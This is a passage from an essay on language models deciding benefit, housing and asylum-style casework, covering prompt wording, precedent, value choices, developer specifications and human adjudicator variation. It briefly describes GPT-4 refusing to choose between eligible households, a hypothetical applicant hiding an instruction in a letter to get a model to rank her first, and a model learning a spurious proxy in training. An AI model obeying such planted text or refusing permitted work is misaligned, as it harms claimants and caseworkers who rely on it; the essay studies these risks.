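Afane, Ouyang and colleagues also measured how far the wording of a prompt changes the result. With help from Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions on the state's unemployment law, including some about workers who quit. In 56% of the questions, they left out at least one fact that the decision depended on, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They first gave each model a short prompt asking for a clear determination, then a longer one with instructions to check every statutory requirement and to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing.

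| Model | Complete files, short prompt | Complete files, long prompt | Incomplete files, short prompt | Incomplete files, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

Under the short prompt, Sonnet 4.5 denied benefit in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The long prompt made all three models more careful, but GPT-5.2 then withheld a decision in many cases that it had enough information to decide. The researchers' method, which has the model list the requirements and check each against the facts before it may decide, answered correctly in 89% of the incomplete cases and 89% of those with enough information.

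Newer models may need less prompting to notice missing information, and real files are messier than complete ones with a fact removed. Someone still has to decide what should happen when information is missing, which is partly a legal decision. The long prompt told the models to assume that a claimant was able and available for work unless the file stated otherwise. The researchers added this instruction to keep the test on the disputed questions. In a live system, the same instruction would create a presumption in the claimant's favour in every file where nobody had asked about ability or availability for work.

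The fuller instructions also call for more fact-finding when the worker and employer disagree about a decisive fact. In the original warehouse file, they disagree about whether the worker asked for her old hours back, so the instructions should lead the model to ask for more evidence. A prompt that required a clear determination could produce a denial from the same documents.

### Precedent, fairness and newer models

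Language models have tended to follow precedent even when the equities of a case favour the opposite outcome. *Judge AI*, whose first version appeared in January 2025, repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a fictional appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half one that undermined it. The experimenters also varied whether the commander was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference.

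Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant sympathy. Where the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Across the whole experiment, precedent had a clear effect on the model's decisions and sympathy had none, and the judges showed the reverse pattern. Law students had behaved much like the model, if anything following precedent slightly more closely.

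The gap between the model and the judges is real but easy to overstate. The sample of judges was small, and they were free not to follow the precedent, which was persuasive rather than binding. In the other three combinations, the model and the judges upheld the conviction at fairly similar rates.

Posner and Saran could not prompt the model to decide as the judges had. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, its decisions still did not depend on the defendant's character, and precedent no longer affected them. An agency could easily make the same mistake by adding a line about compassion that makes decisions no more compassionate and leads the model to follow case law less closely.

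In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared about 50,000 decisions by people and by three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a similar rigidity in the models. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The people, who included judges, balanced the two. Supplying precedents made little difference to the models, which is hard to reconcile with *Judge AI*. Perhaps precedent matters more where it answers a question that the statute leaves open, as it did in the war crimes appeal. In the warehouse claim, the choice between "apply the law" and "reach a fair result" in the prompt might affect the decision more than anything in the file.

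Some findings about older models no longer hold for newer ones, which mostly apply the law more formally. In the car-accident case, the question was whether the law of a state that caps damages applied. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were reluctant to leave a badly injured woman undercompensated. GPT-4o and two of Meta's models similarly avoided the cap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied it exactly when the experimenters' reading required it.

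That is an improvement if the designated reading was the only lawful one, but Posner and Saran doubt that it was. Under the standard, courts must consider contacts including where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. One judge counted the links to Kansas, where the accident happened and the victim was treated, and found the shared home state "trivial" by comparison. GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 runs under the standard. When a legal text allows more than one answer, a model that always gives the same one in effect narrows the law.

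*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows the same narrowing across many models. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai bar-exam essays under the same regulation. They all agreed where the regulation prescribed how to mark. On a point it did not cover, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models followed the majority's reading or came close to it. Marking is not casework, but an agency that chose its model by agreement with a panel of senior staff could lose a respectable minority reading in the same way, even though no one had rejected it.

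### Asking a model what words mean

The best-known argument for using models to interpret legal language comes from Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. In a separate opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*, Newsom made a "modest proposal" that judges consider consulting models about ordinary meaning. He argued that because models train on everything from novels to online comment threads, they can offer statistical evidence of "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words". He later described them as an auxiliary to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

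The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman go further in "Generative Interpretation", an article about contracts. In one of their examples, as *Judge AI* recounts it, the models read "other affiliates" in a royalty agreement as covering companies that became affiliates after the signing, a point the court had overlooked. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model doesn't have to be perfect, only harder to misuse than the alternatives, since a judge can already pick whichever dictionary suits the result he wants.

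In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are harder to misuse. They took 138 short insurance disputes on which more than 1,300 Americans had already given their views. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, some of which reversed the answer options or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Under the plainest wording, three models gave the same answer to every dispute. GPT-4, which matched the public best, predicted the majority view 83% of the time, but only after the researchers had used the human answers to calibrate it. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority view 61% of the time.

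The test was harsh in places because some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small and answered without any reasoning. But even after the researchers set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases.

Results from 2026 are more favourable to the models. GPT-5 gave the same answers in the car-accident experiment after Posner and Saran changed the prompt, though it had precedents and briefs to work from, not just a question about a word. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also answers the long-standing objection that interpretations can't be graded because there is no agreed right answer. It takes terms that the parties to a contract wrote, tests whether interpreters can recover them from the surrounding text, and concludes that they can. Interpretations of a benefits statute can't be checked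 this way, because there is no original clause showing what the legislature would have written about nurseries and evening shifts.

Better models would not answer another objection. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes both that one correct answer exists and that the model can supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but for "good cause" the first is weaker, because the legislature chose a phrase that leaves part of the answer open. Pruss and Allen add that finding ordinary meaning with a model still requires discretionary decisions. The judge decides which word to ask about, and whether ordinary usage should govern when tribunals have spent decades giving the phrase a technical sense. The developer's training choices also affect the answer, and Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges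 Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape those choices.

### Turning benefit rules into code

An agency can also have a model translate the law into conventional software once and then use that software to decide cases. Advocates call the general approach "rules as code", meaning an official version of the rules that a computer can apply and a lawyer can inspect.

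Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments that Georgetown University researchers ran from June 2024 to February 2025 on food aid and Medicaid rules from seven states. In the first, they put eligibility questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o and scored the replies from 1 to 5. The replies were relevant and mostly specific to the right state, but incomplete. Completeness averaged 2.0 when a question asked for all of a programme's conditions at once and 3.1 when it asked about a single condition. The replies were least current and state-specific when a question stated an income and asked whether it was low enough to qualify. Two people scored the replies, and neither was an expert in the states' policies.

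In the other experiments, the researchers gave the models official documents and asked for summaries, machine-readable rules and finally working code. The models did better with detailed prompts and simple logic. The researchers concluded that a model can help with the translation but still needs outside knowledge and human oversight where the logic is complex.

The models they used are now old, so the detailed scores are a poor guide to current ones, but complicated logic has remained a weakness in more recent systems. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the text of legislation and an applicant's details, with British naturalisation among the test areas. It compared their answers with those of a conventional program and describes a failure it calls "exception chain collapse", in which models mishandle exceptions that depend on other exceptions.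 The comparison favours the program, which was given rules already prepared in formal logic. Still, the results suggest that an agency with settled, intricate rules may do better to write them into code than to have a model interpret them afresh for each applicant.

Such software needs a countable substitute for "good cause", which the model would also have to propose. If it suggests a written request for different hours, the reviewer must recognise that as a new legal condition, not just a technical detail. Outsiders are unlikely to catch what the reviewer misses, because no American government agency has made its eligibility code open source, according to Digital Government Hub.

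### A rule that nobody published

Suppose the supplier of a drafting tool adds one sentence to the system prompt: "Treat lack of childcare as good cause only if the claimant asked for different hours in writing." The supplier may have a sensible reason, such as complaints from referees that drafts on childcare were inconsistent. The warehouse worker's written complaint did not ask for different hours, so the tool now drafts a denial for her and will do the same for every parent in her position.

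That sentence functions as a rule because it is fixed before the claim arrives, covers a whole class of people, and can determine who gets benefit. The legislature could have written it into the statute, and the agency might have power to adopt it as a regulation. A court could then decide whether it was consistent with the words "good cause". The supplier has no authority to make such a rule, and a caseworker's authority over the claim in front of him doesn't entitle him to settle the meaning of the phrase for everyone else.

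Publication matters because people can act on a rule only if they know about it. If the woman had known about the condition, she could have sent a one-line request before she resigned. Her lawyer could have argued that the condition was unlawful, but the denial letter might say only that she failed to show good cause, so the lawyer might never learn that the condition exists. The longer the sentence stays in the prompt, the more past decisions will reflect it, and the more it will look like settled practice.

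A sceptic will reply that agencies have always done this. Their manuals, memos and training slides settle what vague phrases mean in thousands of cases, and claimants rarely see them. Colorado's adjudication guide, which the researchers gave to the models, cannot be released to the public. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay about drafting regulations rather than deciding claims, observes that senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates and manage the risks through instructions and oversight. If it is acceptable for agencies to use unpublished manuals, an unpublished prompt seems no worse.

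Secrecy did not begin with language models, but this objection may be a better argument for publishing manuals than for hiding prompts. Prompts also have the advantage that an agency can test changes to them. It can run a thousand old claims through a tool before and after editing a sentence in the prompt and see which outcomes change, whereas it can only guess how staff will respond to a memo.

Still, a prompt differs from a manual in ways that matter to the claimant. Caseworkers read their manual, so they can object when it produces an absurd result. Lipsky's welfare workers enforced their regulations selectively, which was unfair to some clients but kept a bad instruction from affecting everyone. A referee who receives a draft may never have seen the instructions behind it, in which case he can't tell whether a condition comes from the statute or the supplier invented it. The essay on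 rulemaking recommends that officials have the prompts in front of them when they review a model's output, which would take little effort.

A prompt can also change outcomes in ways its author did not intend. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wanted their longer prompt to stop models from deciding incomplete cases, but it also stopped GPT-5.2 from deciding many complete ones. A new memo may confuse human staff too, but they can ask what it means.

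For the same reason, publishing the prompt would not be enough to tell claimants which reading applies to them. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 received the same long instructions and the same law, yet on files with missing facts one gave the right answer 44% of the time and the other 90%. A supplier who replaces the model can therefore change how the agency reads the law without changing the prompt. To show claimants which reading applies, the agency would also have to publish what the tool drafts for a fixed set of sample claims, and rerun those claims after every change of prompt or model.

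## Whose values fill the gaps the law leaves

Even a settled reading of the law can leave an official with a choice. Suppose a city has one open place in transitional housing, a longer-term programme that combines a home with a caseworker's support. Two families in the city's emergency shelter qualify for it. The mother in one is seriously ill and has lost her home three times. The parents in the other have just found work and need a few stable months to save for a deposit. If the rules determine who is eligible but not who comes first, the caseworker assigning the place has to decide whether to help the family in the greatest danger or the one that would gain the most.

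A value judgement in casework is a choice that the law permits but does not dictate. A court can correct a caseworker who misreads the eligibility rules, but he may lawfully choose either of two eligible families. The boundary between legal interpretation and value judgement isn't always sharp, because an official who weighs a parent's duties against an employer's needs under "good cause" will probably present the result as a reading of the statute.

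Value judgements also differ from group bias, which means treating people worse because of their race, sex or a similar characteristic. A caseworker can apply the same principle to every family, and it can still be one the city would reject. An even-handed principle can also affect groups unequally. If disabled people return to homelessness more often after a placement, a caseworker who favours the people most likely to stay housed will house fewer disabled people, even though he treats people with the same prospects identically. An audit that only swaps the race or sex on otherwise identical files would miss both problems.

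### Need, gain and success

Suppose three families want the place, and the city can estimate each family's chance of becoming homeless again within two years. The figures are invented.

| Family | Risk if it stays in the shelter | Risk with transitional housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| C | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Vulnerability-first allocation gives the place to family A, which is in the most danger. Outcome-first allocation is based on what the place would achieve, and its most natural version gives the place to family B, whose risk would fall furthest. But an agency that reports how many of its placements last has a reason to choose family C, which would probably manage without it.

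Different services use different principles. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) explain that American homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, while medical triage often prioritises patients by how much they are expected to improve. They describe such priorities as the product of long social and political processes. Federal policy requires homelessness services to take vulnerability into account, but officials still have to decide what makes a household vulnerable and how much weight to give, for example, an illness compared with a violent former partner.

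### Eight models and ten pairs of households

Pokharel and colleagues tested which principle language models apply when nobody gives them one. They first repeated an experiment in which Kube and colleagues asked 458 online workers to act as homelessness caseworkers. The workers saw ten pairs of households from St. Louis records, with details such as income, disability and number of children. In each pair, they gave one household transitional housing and the other emergency shelter.

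The researchers put the same pairs to eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, ten times each. The prompt explained both services and described providers as deciding by "household need and available resources", but it set no order of priority. In some versions, the models also saw each household's predicted risk (low, medium or high) of needing homelessness services again within two years. A model scored 0 if it always chose the household in greater need and 100 if it always chose the one at lower risk.

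When the models were given only the predictions, each followed one principle consistently, and seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk households. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, with a score of 6. Most of the models therefore tended to go against the priority that American homelessness services use.

The pattern was less clear when the models saw only the household details. A model usually gave the same answer each time it saw a particular pair, but it might favour need in one pair and outcomes in the next. The online workers had been similarly inconsistent. When the models saw both the details and the predictions, nearly all of them moved towards the principle they had followed when they saw only the predictions, as people had. The models' choices changed little when they were asked to make their own predictions first, although a comparable exercise had shifted about a third of the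 people towards outcomes.

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models behaved much like people with no expertise in the subject. That does little to recommend them to a public agency, since a city wouldn't let untrained people allocate its housing. The comparison also rests on only ten pairs. And because any choice of the lower-risk household is scored as outcome-oriented, the score can't distinguish between preferring the family with the most to gain and preferring the family most likely to succeed anyway.

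GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the ground that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it did. That made sense in an experiment that needed answers to compare, but in a live system a refusal might be the most useful output, because it shows the caseworker that he still has a decision to make. Software that retries until it gets a household number would discard that warning.

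### Ranking the households of St. Louis

The second test was closer to the real task. St. Louis, like more than a thousand other North American communities, has used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide who gets help first. People answer questions about where they sleep, how long they have been without a stable home, and whether they have been attacked or have harmed themselves, and a fixed rubric turns their answers into a score. Pokharel and colleagues obtained answers from 2021 to 2024 for 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, along with each household's score on a local scale of medical frailty.

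To keep these records confidential, the researchers ran the models on their own machines, which limited them to small ones. They used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings a model acquires in training) and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Both are far weaker than the models an agency can rent today.

A model cannot reliably sort hundreds of files at once, so the researchers showed it two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing. They covered about 40% of the possible pairs, or about 97,000 comparisons for the families. They then combined the results with a method called rank centrality, which works like a long walk from household to household. The walker tends to move to households that the model chose over the one he is leaving, so he spends the most time at households that beat many others, especially if those others also won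 often. Each household's score is the share of time he spends there.

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model. They compared the resulting lists using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Group | Llama, first run and second | DeepSeek, first run and second | Llama and the official questionnaire score | DeepSeek and the official questionnaire score |
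|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could rank almost anywhere on its second. Agreement with the frailty scale was no better, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.16.

Variation between runs explains some of the disagreement with the official scores. If that variation is random, a list's correlation with any stable score cannot be much higher than the square root of the correlation between runs. For DeepSeek's lists of single adults, that limit is about 0.69, but their highest correlation with either official score was 0.16. So even after allowing for noise, the model was ranking people by something other than what the city measures.

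Llama's negative correlations might reflect a different value rather than a mistake. The prompt asked who should get transitional housing, not who was most vulnerable, and a model that put likely successes first would tend to produce such correlations. But when the researchers looked at which answers best predicted a household's place on the list, they found nothing that resembles a principle. The five most influential answers changed from run to run. In one of Llama's runs on young people, one of the five was a blank answer to the question of whether an abusive relationship had caused the person's homelessness, which no housing department would adopt as a criterion.

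The researchers also checked whether the lists predicted which households had received intensive housing support. They measured how often a household that received it ranked above one that did not, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Among single adults, the figure was 69% for the questionnaire score, 62% for Llama and 51% to 52% for DeepSeek. Among families and young people, no list exceeded 57%, including those based on the official scores. Caseworkers can only offer places that are free that week, so no ranking could have predicted their choices very well. The models' poor results here are therefore weaker evidence against them than the inconsistency between each model's own rankings.

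Critics have argued that the questionnaire behind the official scores is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, so a model that disagrees with the scores isn't necessarily wrong about who is vulnerable. Pokharel and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that a community chose to use these scores but not the model's criteria.

A current model would probably rank the same households more consistently, given GPT-5's consistency in the car-accident experiment. But it might consistently apply a principle other than the city's. If it preferred households likely to succeed, it would depart from the city's policy on every list, whereas the small models did so haphazardly. There is also little reason to expect greater intelligence to settle which family should come first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this point about ethics in general: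 "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

### What the developers have written down

The seven models that favoured low-risk households acquired that tendency in training, though the people who trained them probably weren't thinking about transitional housing. Developers set out more general values for their models, and several publish those values.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It contains a few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that no customer can override, and a much larger set of defaults. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" at the right behaviour when nobody has specified a preference. A caseworking tool relies on such guesses whenever the law leaves a question open and the agency has no written guidance on it. The *Model Spec* (2025) conceded that its defaults would not work for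 all users and contexts.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

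These values don't determine which family gets the place. A model that follows the professional norms of American homelessness services should choose family A. One that minimises harm might choose A because it is in the most danger, or B because the place would prevent the most harm there. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the more general point that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about hard cases.

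OpenAI says the model should work out what the people directing it would want and ask them where necessary. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". This is the right aim for casework, but a tool that ranks hundreds of files overnight may have nobody to ask. If its output format has room only for a list, it will produce one without raising its questions.

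OpenAI has also explained that it doesn't train models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a city states its priorities, the tool should therefore follow them. This policy helps much less when the city states none, because the tool still has to rank one family above the other.

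Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. In casework, a model that relies on character where no rule applies may respond better to a family whose situation nobody foresaw, but an agency may find it harder to predict what the model will do.

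On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models. The code's overriding aim is that people keep meaningful control over AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company is not yet using the draft in training, and that a revised version will guide its models from 2027. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code does not extend to other companies' models just because Microsoft hosts them. A housing department that rents a model from Microsoft therefore has to find out who trained it before it knows which document applies.

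### Buyers, prompt writers and caseworkers

Governments can also influence a model's values through what they agree to buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

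The order applies to federal purchases, so it does not directly bind a state unemployment office or a city housing department that buys its own tool. It would also give them little help with the three families, because neither putting the most vulnerable first nor putting a scarce place where it will do the most good is obviously partisan. A model could stay neutral by setting out both principles and declining to choose, but a model that ranks the families has to apply one of them or some mixture. The exception for judgements that users can see is more useful here, because it suggests that an agency may have a model apply a contestable principle as long as it does so openly.

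The system prompt is the obvious place to state that principle. Its author may be a policy official who knows that city policy gives priority to the most vulnerable, or an engineer at the supplier who has never heard of the policy. The engineer might write "recommend the household most likely to keep its housing" because it sounds like common sense. With that instruction, the model would recommend family C in the table above.

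The caseworker's own query can also imply a principle. "Who needs this place most?" favours family A, and "Who would make the best use of it?" probably favours B or C. He may not notice that his wording has chosen between the two principles. Whoever decides what goes into the file has a similar influence, since both the models and the online workers applied their principles more consistently once they saw risk predictions. An official who adds a risk score to every file, just to be helpful, could shift the whole list towards prioritising outcomes.

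### When the instructions conflict

OpenAI and Microsoft have both published an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Both put their own documents first, then the customer who builds the product, and then the user. OpenAI calls this customer the developer, and Microsoft calls it the operator. In casework, the customer is the agency or its supplier, and the user is the caseworker. If the customer's prompt tells the model to recommend the cases most likely to succeed and the caseworker tells it to put the most endangered family first, the model should follow the prompt under this order.

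The law distributes authority quite differently.

| Source of the instruction | Legal authority over who gets the place | Rank under the developers' documents |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | None | First |
| The supplier, if it writes the system prompt | None of its own | Second |
| The agency, if it writes the system prompt | Sets policy within the law | Second |
| The caseworker | Decides the individual case | Third |

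The ranking suits an agency that writes its own prompt, because its policy should normally bind its staff. It works badly when the supplier writes the prompt, because a company with no power over the allocation then outranks the caseworker who has it. The caseworker can still reject the recommendation, but may not realise that the model has disregarded his instruction, particularly if he can't see the prompt. The agency could avoid this by adding a sentence that tells the model to follow the caseworker on priorities.

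The developers rank first, but in practice they use that position mainly to forbid things. OpenAI's hard rules are meant to stop a model from helping to break the law, so they should block an instruction to rank families by race but are unlikely to block a lawful principle that the city never adopted. Under Microsoft's draft, a model will fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code, so a caseworker may occasionally get no recommendation.

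The statute and the agency's manual are missing from the table because they usually reach the model as documents, not as instructions. According to Hennis, Microsoft's draft gives the content of files no authority by default. Without this rule, an applicant could manipulate the model by hiding a sentence in a letter that tells it to rank her first. But the rule also means that an agency cannot assume its allocation policy will govern just because the policy is in the search database; the agency has to state in the prompt that the policy governs.

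Hennis notes that Microsoft's order of priority does not change duties under law or contract. A city that allocates housing unlawfully can't defend itself by showing that the model followed the right person's instructions.

### Whether trained values carry over

Even if a developer trains a model to care about the people its work affects, that value may not influence how the model ranks shelter residents. This depends on generalisation, meaning how far behaviour learned in some situations extends to others.

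In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did stories of AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits. Teaching a model why to behave in a certain way thus seems to carry over better than training it on examples.

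Jack Lindsey, who studies how models work internally at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training transfer but not that training usually does.

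OpenAI acknowledges the same problem. It says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model trained on sample allocations in which the most vulnerable families also happen to have the most children might learn to count children, do well on every sample, and then rank a dangerously ill single man near the bottom. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, concludes that only using the models will show how closely they follow the document.

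None of this research tested the allocation of public benefits, but the ten-pair experiment is closer to casework. Most of the models favoured outcomes consistently when risk was given as a label, but not when they had to judge the same households from income and disability. A value that looks firm in one test may therefore depend on how the file presents the facts. An agency that tests a model on tidy summaries will learn little about how it handles raw case notes.

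### The argument from democratic authority

A ranking could be consistent, humane and lawful, and people could still object that nobody entitled to choose its values had chosen them. The argument has four premises.

1. The law leaves the choice between need and gain to the city and its officials.
2. Such a choice is legitimate only if it comes from someone whom voters can hold to account, directly or through the people they elect.
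3. When the prompt is silent and the caseworker does not reopen the recommendation, the model's trained tendencies make the choice.
4. Those tendencies come from a developer whom the city's voters did not choose and cannot remove.

If all four are true, the choice lacks democratic authority, even though an official signed it.

How much the law leaves open varies by programme. Federal policy requires American homelessness services to consider vulnerability, so a ranking that ignored it would be a legal error, and rejecting it would not require an argument about democracy. That argument applies to the choices the law leaves open, such as how to compare an adult's illness with a child's age.

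Whether the model makes the choice depends on the agency. In St. Louis, the official scores inform caseworkers' decisions but do not determine them, and a model's ranking could be used the same way. An agency can also make the choice itself by writing its own principle into the prompt and checking that the model applies it. The argument is therefore an objection to leaving the principle out of the prompt more than to using language models.

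OpenAI publishes its Model Spec so that people can criticise it, and has made many changes in response to public feedback. The feedback makes the document better informed, but it doesn't give the company authority to decide how a city uses its discretion, because the people who respond are not the city's electorate and the company is free to ignore them. The city may be able to supply that authority itself. If its council tests a model, finds that it favours low-risk families and adopts it anyway, the council has made that preference its own, and voters can punish the council for it. But a council that buys the model without testing it can hardly have endorsed a preference it didn't know about.

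The demand for accountability is the hardest premise to defend, because human caseworkers don't seem to meet it either. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which homelessness caseworkers sometimes gave more intensive help to households that were less vulnerable but would gain more from it. The caseworkers may have been right, but voters hadn't approved that principle either. If legitimacy required public approval of every value that influences a decision, most of what Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats did would be illegitimate.

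Unlike the developer, the caseworker has legal authority to make the choice, either directly or through his agency, and that authority covers his judgement even where nobody approved the particular value behind it. A supervisor can ask him why he preferred one family, and can retrain or discipline him if the reason is bad, though he may give a respectable reason that wasn't his real one. This doesn't make his values better than the model's. But the comparison with caseworkers weakens the argument without defeating it, since it shows only that democratic control over officials is loose.

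Defenders of the model can also point out that a city can write its principle into a prompt and publish it, whereas a caseworker's values stay in his head. The principle might read: "Put first the household in the greatest danger if it stays in the shelter; between equals, prefer the one that has waited longest." A tenants' group could criticise that sentence, and the council could amend it. OpenAI similarly argues for publishing the Model Spec because a public target helps people tell whether some behaviour is "a bug or a feature". In this respect, a model could give voters more control than they have now, because the council would be debating a principle that previously varied between caseworkers.

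The benefit extends only to values that the prompt states and the model follows. The phrase "the greatest danger" doesn't settle whether a sick adult comes before a frightened child, so the developer's defaults will still fill that gap. The city also can't assume that the model will follow the prompt, as Posner and Saran found when they asked GPT-4o to consider sympathy.

Pokharel and colleagues gave their models no order of priority, so their results don't show whether the models would have followed a stated rule. A city could adapt the ten-pair test to find out. It would write pairs of households, in the form of real case files, in which the one in greater need would gain less from help, and run them with the published sentence in the prompt. If the model chose the more endangered household in 98 of 100 runs, the council could reasonably treat the sentence as a description of what its tool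 does. If it did so in only 60, the sentence would mislead the families who relied on it, and the council would have to change the prompt, change the model or leave the ranking to its staff.

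## Consistency and attention to the individual case

The best argument for using a model is that if the council leaves the ranking to its staff, a family's chances may depend on which caseworker opens its file. Officials judge similar claims very differently, people often wait months for an answer, and some decisions seem to reflect the official's background more than the claimant's. A model that treated similar cases alike could be fairer than these officials even if it understood each case no better than they do.

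### How far officials differ

The best-known evidence comes from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which analysed 133,000 decisions by American asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum in 5% of 426 Colombian cases and another in 88% of 334. Clerks assigned the cases at random, so the two judges should have seen a similar mix. With that many cases, chance would seldom move either rate by more than about five points.

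The researchers called adjudicators outliers if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below their office's average. In an office that grants 40% of claims, that means below 20% or above 60%. Even by this lenient standard, half of the Miami judges were outliers in Colombian cases, as were 31 of the 52 officers in one asylum office in Chinese cases. In another office only 7% of officers were outliers, so people can decide such cases fairly uniformly. Some of the variation was related to the judges' backgrounds. Women granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than men did, and judges who had worked for the immigration authorities granted it less often the longer they had worked there.

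Disability claims show a similar spread. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning an appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after allowing for differences between claimants and hearing offices. A conference paper on the same analysis, also called *Social Security Disability*, adds that the variation fell by five points between 2007 and 2015, which officials credited to quality checks and training. On the commercial site Chronicle Legal, judges' approval rates for the year to July 2026 range from 8.6% to 98.2%. These rates are not adjusted for differences between cases, which must account for some of the range.

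British asylum casework has had problems with quality as well as uniformity. John Tuckett, an inspector of borders and immigration who is independent of the Home Office, calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that 54% of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Assessors found serious errors in another 40% of decisions but thought the outcomes were correct, and they rated the remaining 6% as wrong.

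In a separate Home Office check, 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum lacked enough evidence to support a decision, and Tuckett considered them likely to be incorrect. That is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 6%, though the sample was small and a decision made on too little evidence can still be right.

Decision-makers were often new to the job. In 2023 the Home Office quickly recruited more than 800 of them without testing for the skills the job needs. From April 2024 to May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the role, an annual attrition rate of 42.2%. The Home Office replied that attrition had been higher in 2021. Practice also varied between offices. One unit regularly used a streamlined process for granting claims, while another never used it.

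Delay can be as serious as error. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* (2026) summarises a companion inspection of administrative reviews, in which the Home Office rechecks certain immigration decisions. The standard for completing a review was 28 days, but reviews of applications made within Britain took 185 days on average.

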